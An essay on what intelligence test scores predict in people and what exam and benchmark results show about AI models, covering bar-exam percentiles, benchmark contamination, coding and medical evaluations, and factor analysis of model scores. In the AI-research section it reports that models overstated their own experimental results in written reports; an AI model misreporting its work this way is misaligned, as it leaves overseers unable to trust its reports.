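Education is the outcome most closely tied to test scores and grades, because schools and colleges use them to decide who continues. Getting a good job depends partly on education, but also on contacts, which employers are hiring and what work a person wants. Income depends on all of these and much else. A judge may earn less than a commercial lawyer of lower standing, and two equally able nurses may earn different amounts because one works part-time or lives in a cheaper region.

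No other common measure predicts income much better. Level of education is the best of the predictors Strenze compares, with a correlation of .29. Extraversion correlates with income at .10 and conscientiousness at .07.

The correlation between intelligence and income also depends heavily on the age at which income is measured. At 22, a future surgeon is still studying, while an electrician already earns a wage. The corrected correlation is only .01 for people in their early twenties, but it rises to .27 in their early thirties and .31 in their late thirties, then settles at around .24. When Strenze kept only the studies that tested people before 19 and recorded their success after 29, the average correlation was .23.

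Even that figure is probably too low for income over a whole career. Strenze corrected for mistakes in what people reported, but not for how much a person's income varies from year to year. If one year's income correlates .80 with average income over a career, correcting for this variation raises a correlation of .23 to .29.

*Can Intelligence Predict Income?*, by the sociologist Nicholas Wolfinger for the Institute for Family Studies, reports a much higher correlation of .46 between test scores and family income among about 7,100 American parents. Wolfinger used each family's median income over as many as 26 interviews, which removes most of the year-to-year fluctuation. But the income figure includes spouses' earnings, and the test he used, the Armed Forces Qualification Test, partly measures what people learned at school.

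### Ability, family or schooling?

Intelligence could correlate with success because more intelligent people solve problems better. The correlation could also arise because well-off parents help their children with both tests and careers, or because institutions select people by test score.

Parents' status cannot fully explain why intelligence predicts education. If it did, the correlation of .56 between intelligence and education would equal the correlation between intelligence and parents' status multiplied by the correlation between parents' status and education, which is .55. Intelligence and parents' status would then have to correlate at .56/.55, which is impossible because it is more than 1. The same calculation also gives impossible values for occupation and income.

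However, parents' status leaves out much of a child's home life, such as divorce and how much parents read to their children. Siblings share most of these circumstances, so researchers can compare them to see whether the higher scorer still does better. *A Reanalysis of The Bell Curve* (1995), by Sanders Korenman and Christopher Winship, used this method to check Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray's argument in *The Bell Curve* (1994) that intelligence matters more than parents' status for success in America. Comparing siblings gave little reason to think that Herrnstein and Murray had overestimated the effect of test scores on adult success. But Korenman and Winship concluded that the book had measured family background badly, and that background as a whole mattered at least as much as test scores.

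Sibling comparisons don't control for everything, because brothers and sisters can differ in health, friends and how their parents treat them. Measurement error also makes up a larger share of the difference between two siblings' scores than of a single score. If siblings' scores correlate .50 and the test has a reliability of .90, the reliability of the difference is only (.90 − .50)/(1 − .50), or .80. The added error makes the effect of ability look smaller than it is.

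If ability itself affects life outcomes, much of its influence seems to come through schooling. The sociologist Robert Hauser examined this using the Wisconsin Longitudinal Study, which has followed about 10,000 people who finished high school in 1957. He concluded that ability affects occupational standing mostly by affecting how much education people get. Falch and Sandgren Massih reached a similar conclusion about earnings between the ages of 20 and 65, using a test taken at age 10, before the children had made any choices about schooling that could affect their scores.

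A rough calculation for income uses the correlations in Strenze's review. Intelligence correlates .56 with education and .20 with income, and education correlates .29 with income. Among people with the same education, the remaining effect of intelligence on income, in standard deviations, is

direct effect = (.20 − .56 × .29) / (1 − .56²) = .05

Schooling would then account for the other .15, about three-quarters of the total. But if the correlation between intelligence and income is .23, as in the better studies, the direct effect of intelligence is .10 and schooling accounts for little more than half. For family income, Wolfinger's estimate of schooling's share is close to half.

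These figures do not show why schooling pays. It may teach useful skills, or a degree may help its holder get a job regardless of what they learned. *Diversifying Society's Leaders?* (Chetty, Deming and Friedman, 2023) studies the effect of the college itself by comparing waitlisted applicants whom Ivy-Plus colleges admitted with those they turned down. Other Ivy-Plus colleges were no more likely to admit the first group than the second, which suggests that the final choice had little to do with ability and might have depended, for instance, on whether a college needed another musician for its orchestra.

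Attending an Ivy-Plus college instead of a leading public university raised the chance of reaching the top 1% of earners by about half and almost tripled the chance of working at a prestigious firm, but had little effect on average earnings. Teaching, contacts or the college's name could explain these gains. For applicants near the borderline, an almost arbitrary admissions decision changed their chances of a very high income or a job at a prestigious firm.

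There is less evidence that test scores directly help people get better jobs. Strenze found only one published study of this, by Charles Tittle and Thomas Rotolo (2000), which reported that IQ predicted income and occupation better in American states where employers used more tests. In Strenze's own comparison, IQ was also a better predictor among workers who had taken an IQ test for their current occupation than among those who had not, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Both studies had problems with their data.

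### The highest earners

The correlations so far cover the whole range of incomes, but the pattern could differ at the top. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory military test. Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

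If ability and income had a straight-line relationship with a correlation of .40, men at the 90th percentile of income would have an average IQ of 108 and those at the 99th would average 114, so an average of 115 is not surprising. It is surprising, however, that ability stopped rising with income. Keuschnigg and colleagues think that luck and the social environment people are born into probably matter more at the top, according to the University of Amsterdam (2023). They did not measure luck directly, so this is a guess about what explains differences in income where ability does not.

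In Finland, unlike in Sweden, average ability keeps rising with earnings within the top tenth of earners. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, compared conscripts' test scores with their earnings at ages 35 to 45, the same ages as in the Swedish data. Below the top tenth, the results closely resemble Sweden's. Above that, ability rose faster. The average test score was at about the 60th percentile for men at the 80th percentile of earnings, about the 68th for men at the 90th, and the 80th for the top 1%.

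Terviö could not explain the difference between the Swedish and Finnish results. The two countries may divide income from wages and from capital differently, which would matter most for business owners. Sweden also tested men before military service, while Finland tested them during it. The Finnish data replace the wages of the top 1% with a single figure, but this should weaken the link between scores and wages at the top, so it probably doesn't explain why Finland shows no plateau. Until someone explains the difference, we can't assume that the plateau found among Swedish men applies to high earners in general.

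In American data, test scores also seem to predict later outcomes better than grades do. Chetty and colleagues found that Ivy-Plus applicants with higher SAT or ACT scores did substantially better after college, even after adjusting for the college they attended. In *Should Selective College Admissions be Test-Optional?*, Deming writes that an applicant with an SAT score of 1600 had about a 20% chance of later attending a top graduate school, compared with 10% for one with a score of 1300. The chance was only slightly higher for applicants with a high school GPA of 4.0 than for those with 3.3 (15% compared with 13%).

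Chetty and colleagues found almost no connection between high school GPA and predicted earnings. Range restriction and differences in marking between schools probably help explain this, as they do for college grades. GPA did predict success when they compared applicants from the same high school. They warn that their results may not apply beyond Ivy-Plus applicants.

The Swedish and American findings can both be true because Keuschnigg and colleagues asked how able high earners are, while Chetty and colleagues asked how likely able people are to succeed. Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 men have high test scores, and that these high scorers make up 40 of the 100 best-paid men and 360 of the next 900. The share of high scorers is 40% in both groups, so ability no longer rises with pay. Yet a high scorer has a 2% chance of reaching the top 100, compared with 0.75% for everyone else.

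The link between skills and income may also differ between the two economies. Strenze cites a comparison of 22 countries by Eric Hanushek and colleagues (2013) in which adults' skill with numbers had the strongest link with income in the United States and one of the weakest in Sweden. Keuschnigg and colleagues had actual wages over 11 years, whereas Chetty and colleagues mostly had to predict top earnings from where people worked at 25. Those predictions could exaggerate the importance of test scores if the firms that hire graduates into well-paid careers select people who test well.

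### Health, accidents and happiness

Outside education and work, most correlations with intelligence are small. Strenze lists averages from other meta-analyses, including .25 with becoming the leader of a group, −.12 with traffic accidents, −.07 with reoffending among criminals and .05 with happiness. A correlation of .05 means that someone of above-average intelligence has a 52% chance of being happier than average.

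Grades can predict some outcomes better than intelligence does. Hauser and Alberto Palloni (2011) looked at which members of the Wisconsin study were still alive in their late sixties. People with higher IQs in adolescence were more likely to have survived, but their high school class rank accounted for all of this link. Hauser and Palloni suggest that class rank reflects lasting habits, such as doing things responsibly and on time, which could also help people look after their health. The study included only people who had finished high school, so it cannot show whether the result holds for those who dropped out.

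### Do intelligence tests miss good judgment?

Accidents, debts and bad investments often follow from poor decisions, and intelligent people make those too. The psychologists Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak argue that rational thinking is partly separate from intelligence. They define rational thinking as forming beliefs that fit the evidence and choosing actions that serve one's goals. People taking an intelligence test are told that there is a problem and asked to do their best, but in ordinary life they first have to notice that their immediate answer might be wrong.

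A well-known puzzle by Shane Frederick shows the difference. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Most adults can do this arithmetic, but many don't check their answer. Stanovich, West and Toplak attribute such errors to a lack of reflection rather than a lack of computing power.

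Myside bias is the tendency to judge arguments more favourably when they support one's own opinion. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013) reports that the size of this bias has very little to do with intelligence. An intelligent person may just be better at finding reasons for what they already believe.

Weak correlations on single tasks can understate the true relationship, though. Many of these studies tested university students, whose range of ability is narrow, and used only one or two questions, which makes a test unreliable. Both lower the correlation. If a reasoning task has a reliability of .40, an intelligence test has a reliability of .90 and the underlying abilities correlate .50, the observed correlation will be only .30.

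The overlap with intelligence is much larger when researchers add many tasks together. Stanovich, West and Toplak built a long test of rational thinking, described in *The Rationality Quotient* (2016), and total scores on it correlated about .7 with a measure of cognitive ability. School exams correlate about as strongly with intelligence tests. Nikki Blacksmith and colleagues (2019) went further, calling decision-making tests and general mental ability "theoretically distinct but empirically redundant".

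A correlation of .7 leaves about half of the variation unexplained, and some of that half could still affect people's lives. Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff (2007) looked for such an effect among 360 adults from varied backgrounds. They tested decision-making competence by checking, for example, whether people changed their answers when the same facts were reworded or kept spending on a failing plan because they had already paid for it, and how well they knew the limits of their own knowledge. Participants also went through a list of bad outcomes, from throwing away food they had bought to spending a night in jail, and reported which ones they had experienced. People who did better on the test reported fewer bad outcomes, even after the researchers controlled for scores on a matrix puzzle test and a reading test.

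Controlling for two short tests cannot remove all the influence of ability, however. The decision test may have predicted outcomes partly because it picked up ability that the other tests missed, as with teachers' ratings of how organised a child is. The participants were also reporting past events, and going through a divorce or debt may have changed how they make decisions. A better study would measure ability with a full set of tests, measure decision-making separately, and follow people for years, as the studies of income do.

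## What does it show when a machine passes a human exam?

A person's test score at least roughly predicts things the test doesn't measure, such as college grades or a later career. AI developers invite the same kind of prediction when they announce that a model has passed an exam written for people. When OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023, it listed the model's results on the SAT, the bar exam for American lawyers and other tests next to the scores of human candidates. Someone who reads that a model beat most aspiring lawyers may conclude that it could do much of a lawyer's work.

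### Why one exam can stand for many skills

If a law student answers 80% of 200 exam questions correctly, we can expect about 80% on another 200 questions of the same kind. This is ordinary sampling, and it works for a machine as well as for a person, provided that neither has seen the questions before. But clients want a lawyer who can do more than answer exam questions correctly, such as notice what they forgot to mention and remember what they said last week.

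Exams leave most of this out because human skills tend to go together. Psychologists agree that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, though they disagree about why. Examiners can also ignore anything that practically every candidate can do. A bar exam does not check whether candidates would invent a court case and cite it to a judge, because people who know enough law to pass very rarely do that.

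A language model acquires its skills differently from people. Its developers adjust billions of internal numbers until the model predicts text well, then train it further on tasks whose results they can grade. It may learn contract law before it learns to do something every law student can do. Freiesleben cites studies suggesting that models can score extremely high on reasoning and very low on working memory, two abilities that are correlated in people.

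Suppose that, among human lawyers, scores on a law exam correlate .60 with skill at handling clients. A lawyer who scores 1.5 standard deviations above average on the exam should then be about 0.9 standard deviations above average at handling clients. If the two skills are unrelated among models, a model with the same exam score should be expected to handle clients only as well as the average model, which could be far better or worse than the average lawyer.

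### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The Uniform Bar Exam gives half its marks for 200 multiple-choice questions and half for essays and practical writing tasks. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, around the top 10% of test takers. The researchers who ran the test put the score at 297, which Tech Brew (2024) reports is enough to pass in every jurisdiction.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find the source of OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 scored in the top 10%. OpenAI had not documented the source, but a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating it. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4 with stronger groups.

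| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written part |
|---|---|---|---|
| July candidates | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th–48th | 69th | 15th |

These percentiles are estimates too. The July figure comes from an Illinois exam similar but not identical to the Uniform Bar Exam, and the other two rows assume that scores follow a normal distribution. The researchers who first tested GPT-4 reject Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Still, a percentile based mainly on people who have already failed once is a poor guide to how a model compares with lawyers. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but found problems with the essay marking, so the essay score is less certain.

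GPT-4's other results are more informative about bundling. It placed between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on the Advanced Placement exam in English literature, which American high school pupils take, and at about the 54th on the writing section of the GRE. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the bar exam result rose by 80 percentile points, while the GRE writing result did not rise.

Among Spearman's schoolboys, English and mathematics correlated at .64. If the bar exam and the literature exam were as closely related, only about 2% of people at the 90th percentile on the bar exam would fall below the 22nd on the literature exam, compared with about 10% of people at the 62nd percentile. GPT-4's profile would be odd for a person, though less so if its bar exam score was at the 62nd percentile, as Martínez estimates, than at the 90th, as OpenAI reported. Both percentages are probably too high, because law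 graduates should do better at English literature than high school pupils do.

Martínez also argues that GPT-4 effectively took a closed-book exam with the book open, because its training text contained so much law. A human candidate who has memorised the law also has it available in the exam room, but memorising it takes a person months of disciplined study. A pass is therefore evidence of a person's diligence and understanding, neither of which a model needs to absorb the same text.

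Passing a law exam doesn't show that an AI system can be relied on to cite real cases. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three lawyers sanctioned by a federal judge in Wyoming for citing cases that an AI system had made up.

The argument about GPT-4's percentile is now mostly of historical interest. Newer models are far stronger, and developers compare them on harder work, such as repairing software or designing experiments that run for days. But companies and journalists still interpret scores much as they did then.

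### Should AI models take human tests at all?

Sühr and colleagues think researchers should stop using human tests to measure human traits in AI. They compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse, so a reading of zero wouldn't mean it had died.

One argument is that psychologists develop and check each test on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and models are not part of that population. Unless researchers show that a test measures the same thing in the same way in people and models, a property called measurement invariance, the same score may reflect different things. The trait a test measures in people may not exist in a model in any similar form.

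Personality tests show how easily a human-looking score can mislead. Suppose a questionnaire measures extraversion with two statements, "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", rated from 1 to 5. The second is scored in reverse, so a rating of 4 becomes 2. A model that answers 4 to everything gets an average of 3, and human averages on one such test run from 2.89 to 3.66. The model would look like an ordinary person even though it had ignored the content of both statements. Sühr and colleagues report that some models produce balanced scores this way.

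They extend the criticism to benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. MMLU, a popular multiple-choice benchmark, has 1,763 questions in law and 303 in chemistry. Suppose one model gets 90% in law and 50% in chemistry, and another gets 60% and 95%. The first model leads by 84% to 65% if every question counts equally, but the second leads by 78% to 70% if the two subjects count equally. No theory of intelligence explains why law should count nearly six times as much as chemistry.

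Many benchmark designers do not try to justify what their scores mean. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, cite a review of 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half had a contested definition, or no definition, of what they were supposed to measure, and nearly half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it.

There is also a good case for giving machines human tests. Freiesleben recommends starting from theories of human ability because people will understand a word like "reasoning" in its human sense whatever the researchers intend. If models turn out to have a different pattern of abilities, researchers can revise the theory. They can also check the theory more thoroughly than psychologists can, because it is easy to give the same model hundreds of tests.

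Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks can rank models usefully. When researchers rebuilt two well-known image recognition tests with new pictures, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed the same. But such rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, which rules out most comparisons between commercial models and all comparisons with people.

Their argument is strong against saying that a model has an IQ of 130 in the sense that a person does, but weaker against using the tests at all. Correct answers to new questions about tax law show that a model can answer such questions, which an accountant may find useful without any claim about intelligence. Human results on the same questions show how hard they are for people.

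### When the answers are in the training data

If a test has leaked, passing it doesn't even show that a model can answer similar questions. The problem is older than language models. In the 1960s, Thomas Evans's ANALOGY program solved analogy problems of the kind found in intelligence tests. According to *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), developers who know the tasks in advance can work out the solutions and write them into the program, so the test measures the developers' intelligence.

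Developers train models on enormous amounts of public text, which may by accident include test questions and answers. Researchers call this contamination. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults in public software projects. The model gets a description of a fault and the code from before it was repaired, and has to fix the fault. A program then runs hidden tests on the result. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after experienced engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems and removed the unsuitable ones.

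In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that engineers re-examined 138 problems that an OpenAI model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one problem, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the instructions never mentioned, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. In another, the instructions described one fault but the tests checked repairs to three.

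By that count, at least 82 of the 500 problems were close to impossible to solve fairly. A model that solved all the others would score 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had earlier put the error rate at 5% to 10%, but the group now rates the benchmark as flawed.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the instructions did not mention. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later release of the software. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had improved over the previous six months.

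OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce details of some original problems or repairs. Gemini reproduced the exact code change and parts of the description when given only a problem's identification number. Bad questions lower scores and leaked answers raise them, and the combination favors models that have memorized the answers. A model that has seen the original repair can supply a function name that other models would have to guess.

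OpenAI had a commercial reason to dismiss this test, since Anthropic's models had led it for most of its history, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. But OpenAI found the same fault in its own model and published examples that anyone can check. It did not estimate how many points contamination had added to each model's score.

Developers can also inflate results deliberately. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the company's Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". The team had used different models for different benchmarks, so the results did not all come from a single model.

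### Medicine

A clean test with correct answers may still be a poor guide to the work. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study published in *Science* that went well beyond multiple-choice questions. Microsoft AI's system, MAI-DxO, worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests, as a doctor would. It correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for general physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

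*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less encouraging result from a University of Oxford trial. In the trial, 1,298 people in Britain decided what might be wrong in a described medical situation and where to seek help. Chatbots given the descriptions directly named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same chatbots named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

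The studies are compatible because they tested different things. In a simulated case, every question gets an accurate answer, whereas a worried person may leave out the symptom that matters or misunderstand the advice. Suppose users give a chatbot all the facts half the time, it is then right 95% of the time, and users recognise the right answer among its suggestions 70% of the time. If all other cases end in failure, users will be right about 33% of the time.

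The Oxford trial used models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information. That would raise the figure for users but might not change any exam score. The Microsoft study is good evidence that AI can outperform generalists at diagnosis when the information is reliable. A hospital would still need a trial with its own patients and staff, just as an employer can't tell from a job knowledge test whether someone will turn up on time.

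### Software

Programming allows a closer comparison, because the people who maintain a software project decide whether to accept changes to it. METR asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written repairs to SWE-bench Verified problems without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers judged about half of the repairs that passed the automatic tests not good enough to accept.

To allow for inconsistent reviewing, METR also gave the maintainers human repairs that the projects had accepted, and they approved only 68%. METR therefore counted a model with 34% approval as reaching 50% of the human standard. On this scale, the maintainers' scores were about 24 percentage points below the automatic ones. Some of the rejected code was just untidy, but some broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the fault. The gap exaggerates how much worse the models would do in practice,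 because they had a single attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise the code after criticism. The newest model in the study dates from 2025.

Cognition, a company that sells an AI programming agent, built a benchmark around the maintainers' standard. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 developers each spent over 40 hours per task turning their judgment into written criteria. Programs check some criteria and an AI model checks others. A solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero. One task required sending all warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the rest. The output was identical, but a later change to the function would have split the message in two.

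Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and less explicit instructions. A model has to notice, for example, that a fault described in one part of the code also exists in another.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
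| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. These scores are average marks, not the share of the work that maintainers would accept. On version 1.1 of the test, SWE-2 was less than five points behind the leader, but on version 2.0 it was more than twenty behind. Two models that score nearly the same when the instructions are clear can differ a great deal when they have to work out what the user wants.

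Lu and colleagues keep the tasks secret to prevent contamination, which makes the results harder for outsiders to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* rates version 1.1 "Not enough info". The benchmark also applies criteria written in advance, so it only approximates what maintainers would decide if they saw the code.

### AI research

AI companies want models to do AI research, but the results of two recent tests seem to conflict on whether they can. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight research problems. The model chose experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the best human expert on each task. It was 2.3 times as efficient, needing about 43% as much experimental computing to reach the same score, and it cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. Because there were only eight tasks, the true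 multiple for efficiency could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models overstated these results in their written reports.

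The results differ partly because the tests involved different models, and Opus 5.5 is newer. The tests also demanded different skills. In TasteVal, people had already chosen the problem and the measure of success, and the model had to search efficiently, while in the other test the model had to come up with the idea. That test used only one human invention, so it cannot show how often models would fail with others.

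*AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports on a Berkeley benchmark in which the key code is deleted from published computer science papers and an AI agent has to write something better. Opus 5.5 succeeded in 58% of the tasks. Remembering the original code would not have been enough, because the agent had to beat it.

Models do worse when no program can score the result. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' judgments on 60% of 92 pairs, while researchers agreed with those judgments about 77% of the time. With so few pairs, the model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it may have done barely better than chance. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with work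 researchers later published. The proposals matched the broad directions of that work but fell far behind on specific approaches.

Epoch AI also tried models on its own office work, such as designing graphics and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models earned 65% of the marks on average. A person still has to find and fix the problems in work that meets only two-thirds of the requirements.

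The closest thing to a measure of job performance is METR's investigation of research at Anthropic. In November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI was doing some of the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. This finding is strong evidence that models are useful in real research, even if they cannot yet do all of it. But it is not fully independent of test scores, because METR measured progress partly with an index built from benchmarks.

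### Results that no exam contained

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with a research system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model. The theorem limits how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones on certain problems. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), the system found the proof on the third day of a run. On 2 December Anthropic published a five-page solution to the invariant subspace problem. The problem, open for decades, asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some smaller closed subspace, other than zero, into itself. An internal Claude model showed that the answer is no by constructing a counterexample.

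Contamination cannot explain these results, because nobody had written down the answers. Bad marking cannot explain them either, since computer programs checked every step of the proofs and mathematicians confirmed them. Nor do the results depend on treating a score as a human trait, which Sühr and colleagues criticise, because a proof is valuable in itself and not as a measure of something else. The proofs are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI models can only repeat what they have read.

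Solving an open problem does not show how often a system succeeds. If a system has a 2% chance of solving each open problem and its developers try it on 100, the chance of at least one success is 87%. Mathematicians would consider that a triumph, because a proof checker can discard the other 98 or so attempts with little effort. A doctor who was right 2% of the time would be dangerous, and no program can check a diagnosis before the patient acts on it.

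The proofs do not settle the bundling question either. We could safely assume that a person who had proved one of these theorems could also judge a research proposal in their own field and tell when their own results had failed. The models that did badly on such tasks were not the ones that found the proofs, so the stronger models may be able to do these tasks. Researchers would have to test them to find out.

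## Is there a general factor in the scores of AI models?

Researchers can use factor analysis, the method psychologists apply to intelligence tests, to check whether skills that correlate in people also correlate in AI models. The analysis uses models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. If the models that do best in mathematics also tend to do best in law and programming, benchmark scores will correlate positively and a general factor can summarise them.

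A general factor describes how models differ from each other, not how good they are. A group of weak models can have a strong general factor if the models that do better on one test also do better on the others. A skill that every model has, such as writing grammatical English, will not correlate with other skills, because the models do not differ in it.

### The first factor studies

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the results of 29 language models on 27 tasks. Scores on any two tasks correlated .56 on average. Three factors accounted for 82% of the variation in scores, and the researchers interpreted them as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). The three-factor model fitted poorly by the usual standards, as expected with so few language models. Nine of the 29 were versions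 of OpenAI's GPT-3, so the sample was less varied than its size suggests.

The three factors correlated with one another, so a general factor could lie above them, as in the layered model of human abilities. The correlations give a rough estimate of how strongly each factor would load on it. Comprehension correlated .51 with reasoning and .43 with language modelling, and those two correlated .22 with each other. The square of comprehension's loading is therefore about .51 × .43 / .22, or 1.0, which would make the general factor practically the same as comprehension. Comprehension was also the factor most closely related to a model's size, measured by its number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts), with a correlation of .70.

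In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, removed near-copies and kept 591. Scores on all 12 tests correlated positively with one another, with an average correlation of .73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. For people, they give an average correlation of .45 to .50 and a general factor that accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation.

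Part of this difference comes from the tests. The machine tests had a median reliability of .97, because many had hundreds of questions and models do not get tired. The human tests probably have reliabilities of .75 to .80 in practice. Correcting the human correlations for a reliability of .80 raises them to between .56 and .63, while the machine figure only rises to .75. The machine tests were also more alike, because nine of the 12 came from a single benchmark, MMLU, and none tested spatial reasoning.

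Ilić and Gignac expected to find four narrower factors below the general one, modelled on human abilities, but they found only one narrower factor, which combined reading and knowledge. Other researchers have also found a single dominant factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six creative domains. One factor accounted for 81.5% of the variation, and it remained after the researchers controlled for reasoning ability.

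However, the number of factors depends partly on the method. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analysed 5,055 models' answers to 858 individual questions and reports three factors: quantitative reasoning, everyday common sense and resistance to popular misconceptions. Its procedure makes each factor cover a distinct set of questions as far as possible. This tends to spread a general factor across several narrower ones, so the result does not rule out a general factor. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found a general factor in its data, along with extra links between benchmarks with similar content, such as two that both include mathematics.

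### One scale for 179 models

A single factor is convenient because few models take the same tests. Old models never took the newest benchmarks, and developers stop using a benchmark once every new model gets nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the overlaps to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. If models A and B share one benchmark, and B and C share another, the scale can compare A with C. Each score depends on the model's capability, the benchmark's difficulty and a slope, which says how sharply scores rise with capability:

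score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, at 0 and its slope at 1. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts that they will score about 83% and 93% on WinoGrande.

The formula assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, so a good fit does not prove there is only one ability. Ho and colleagues say the assumption is false but useful. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the predictions explained 71% of the variation on average. The errors followed a pattern in which Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the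 reverse. In a separate analysis, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found a second component that he called "Claudiness", a profile of strong programming with weak vision and mathematics.

Estimated capability rose steadily over time, even though neither the formula nor the data included release dates. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which built a similar scale, found a correlation of .88 between capability and release date across 757 models. The general factor may therefore mostly reflect progress over time.

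### How progress can create a general factor

Suppose eight models take a chess test and a translation test. Of the four released in 2024, one scored 40 on both tests, one scored 60 on both, one scored 40 in chess and 60 in translation, and one scored 60 in chess and 40 in translation. Among these four, knowing a model's chess score doesn't help predict its translation score. By 2026 developers have raised both skills by 20 points, and the four new models have every combination of 60 and 80.

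The correlation between chess and translation is zero within each year, but .50 across all eight models. Release date explains half of the variation in each skill, and it makes them correlate even though they are otherwise unrelated:

correlation due to date = √(share of first skill explained by date) × √(share of second explained by date) = √.5 × √.5 = .5

Among twelve such skills, every pair would correlate at .50. The leading component, the weighted total that captures the most variation, would account for 54% of it ((1 + 11 × .5)/12). That is about as much as in human intelligence tests, even though the skills would be uncorrelated among models of the same age.

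Psychologists would have the same problem if they tested children of all ages together and compared the raw scores. Older children know more words and can throw a ball further, so vocabulary and throwing distance would correlate. An IQ score avoids this by comparing each child with others of the same age. AI leaderboards, by contrast, usually rank old and new models together.

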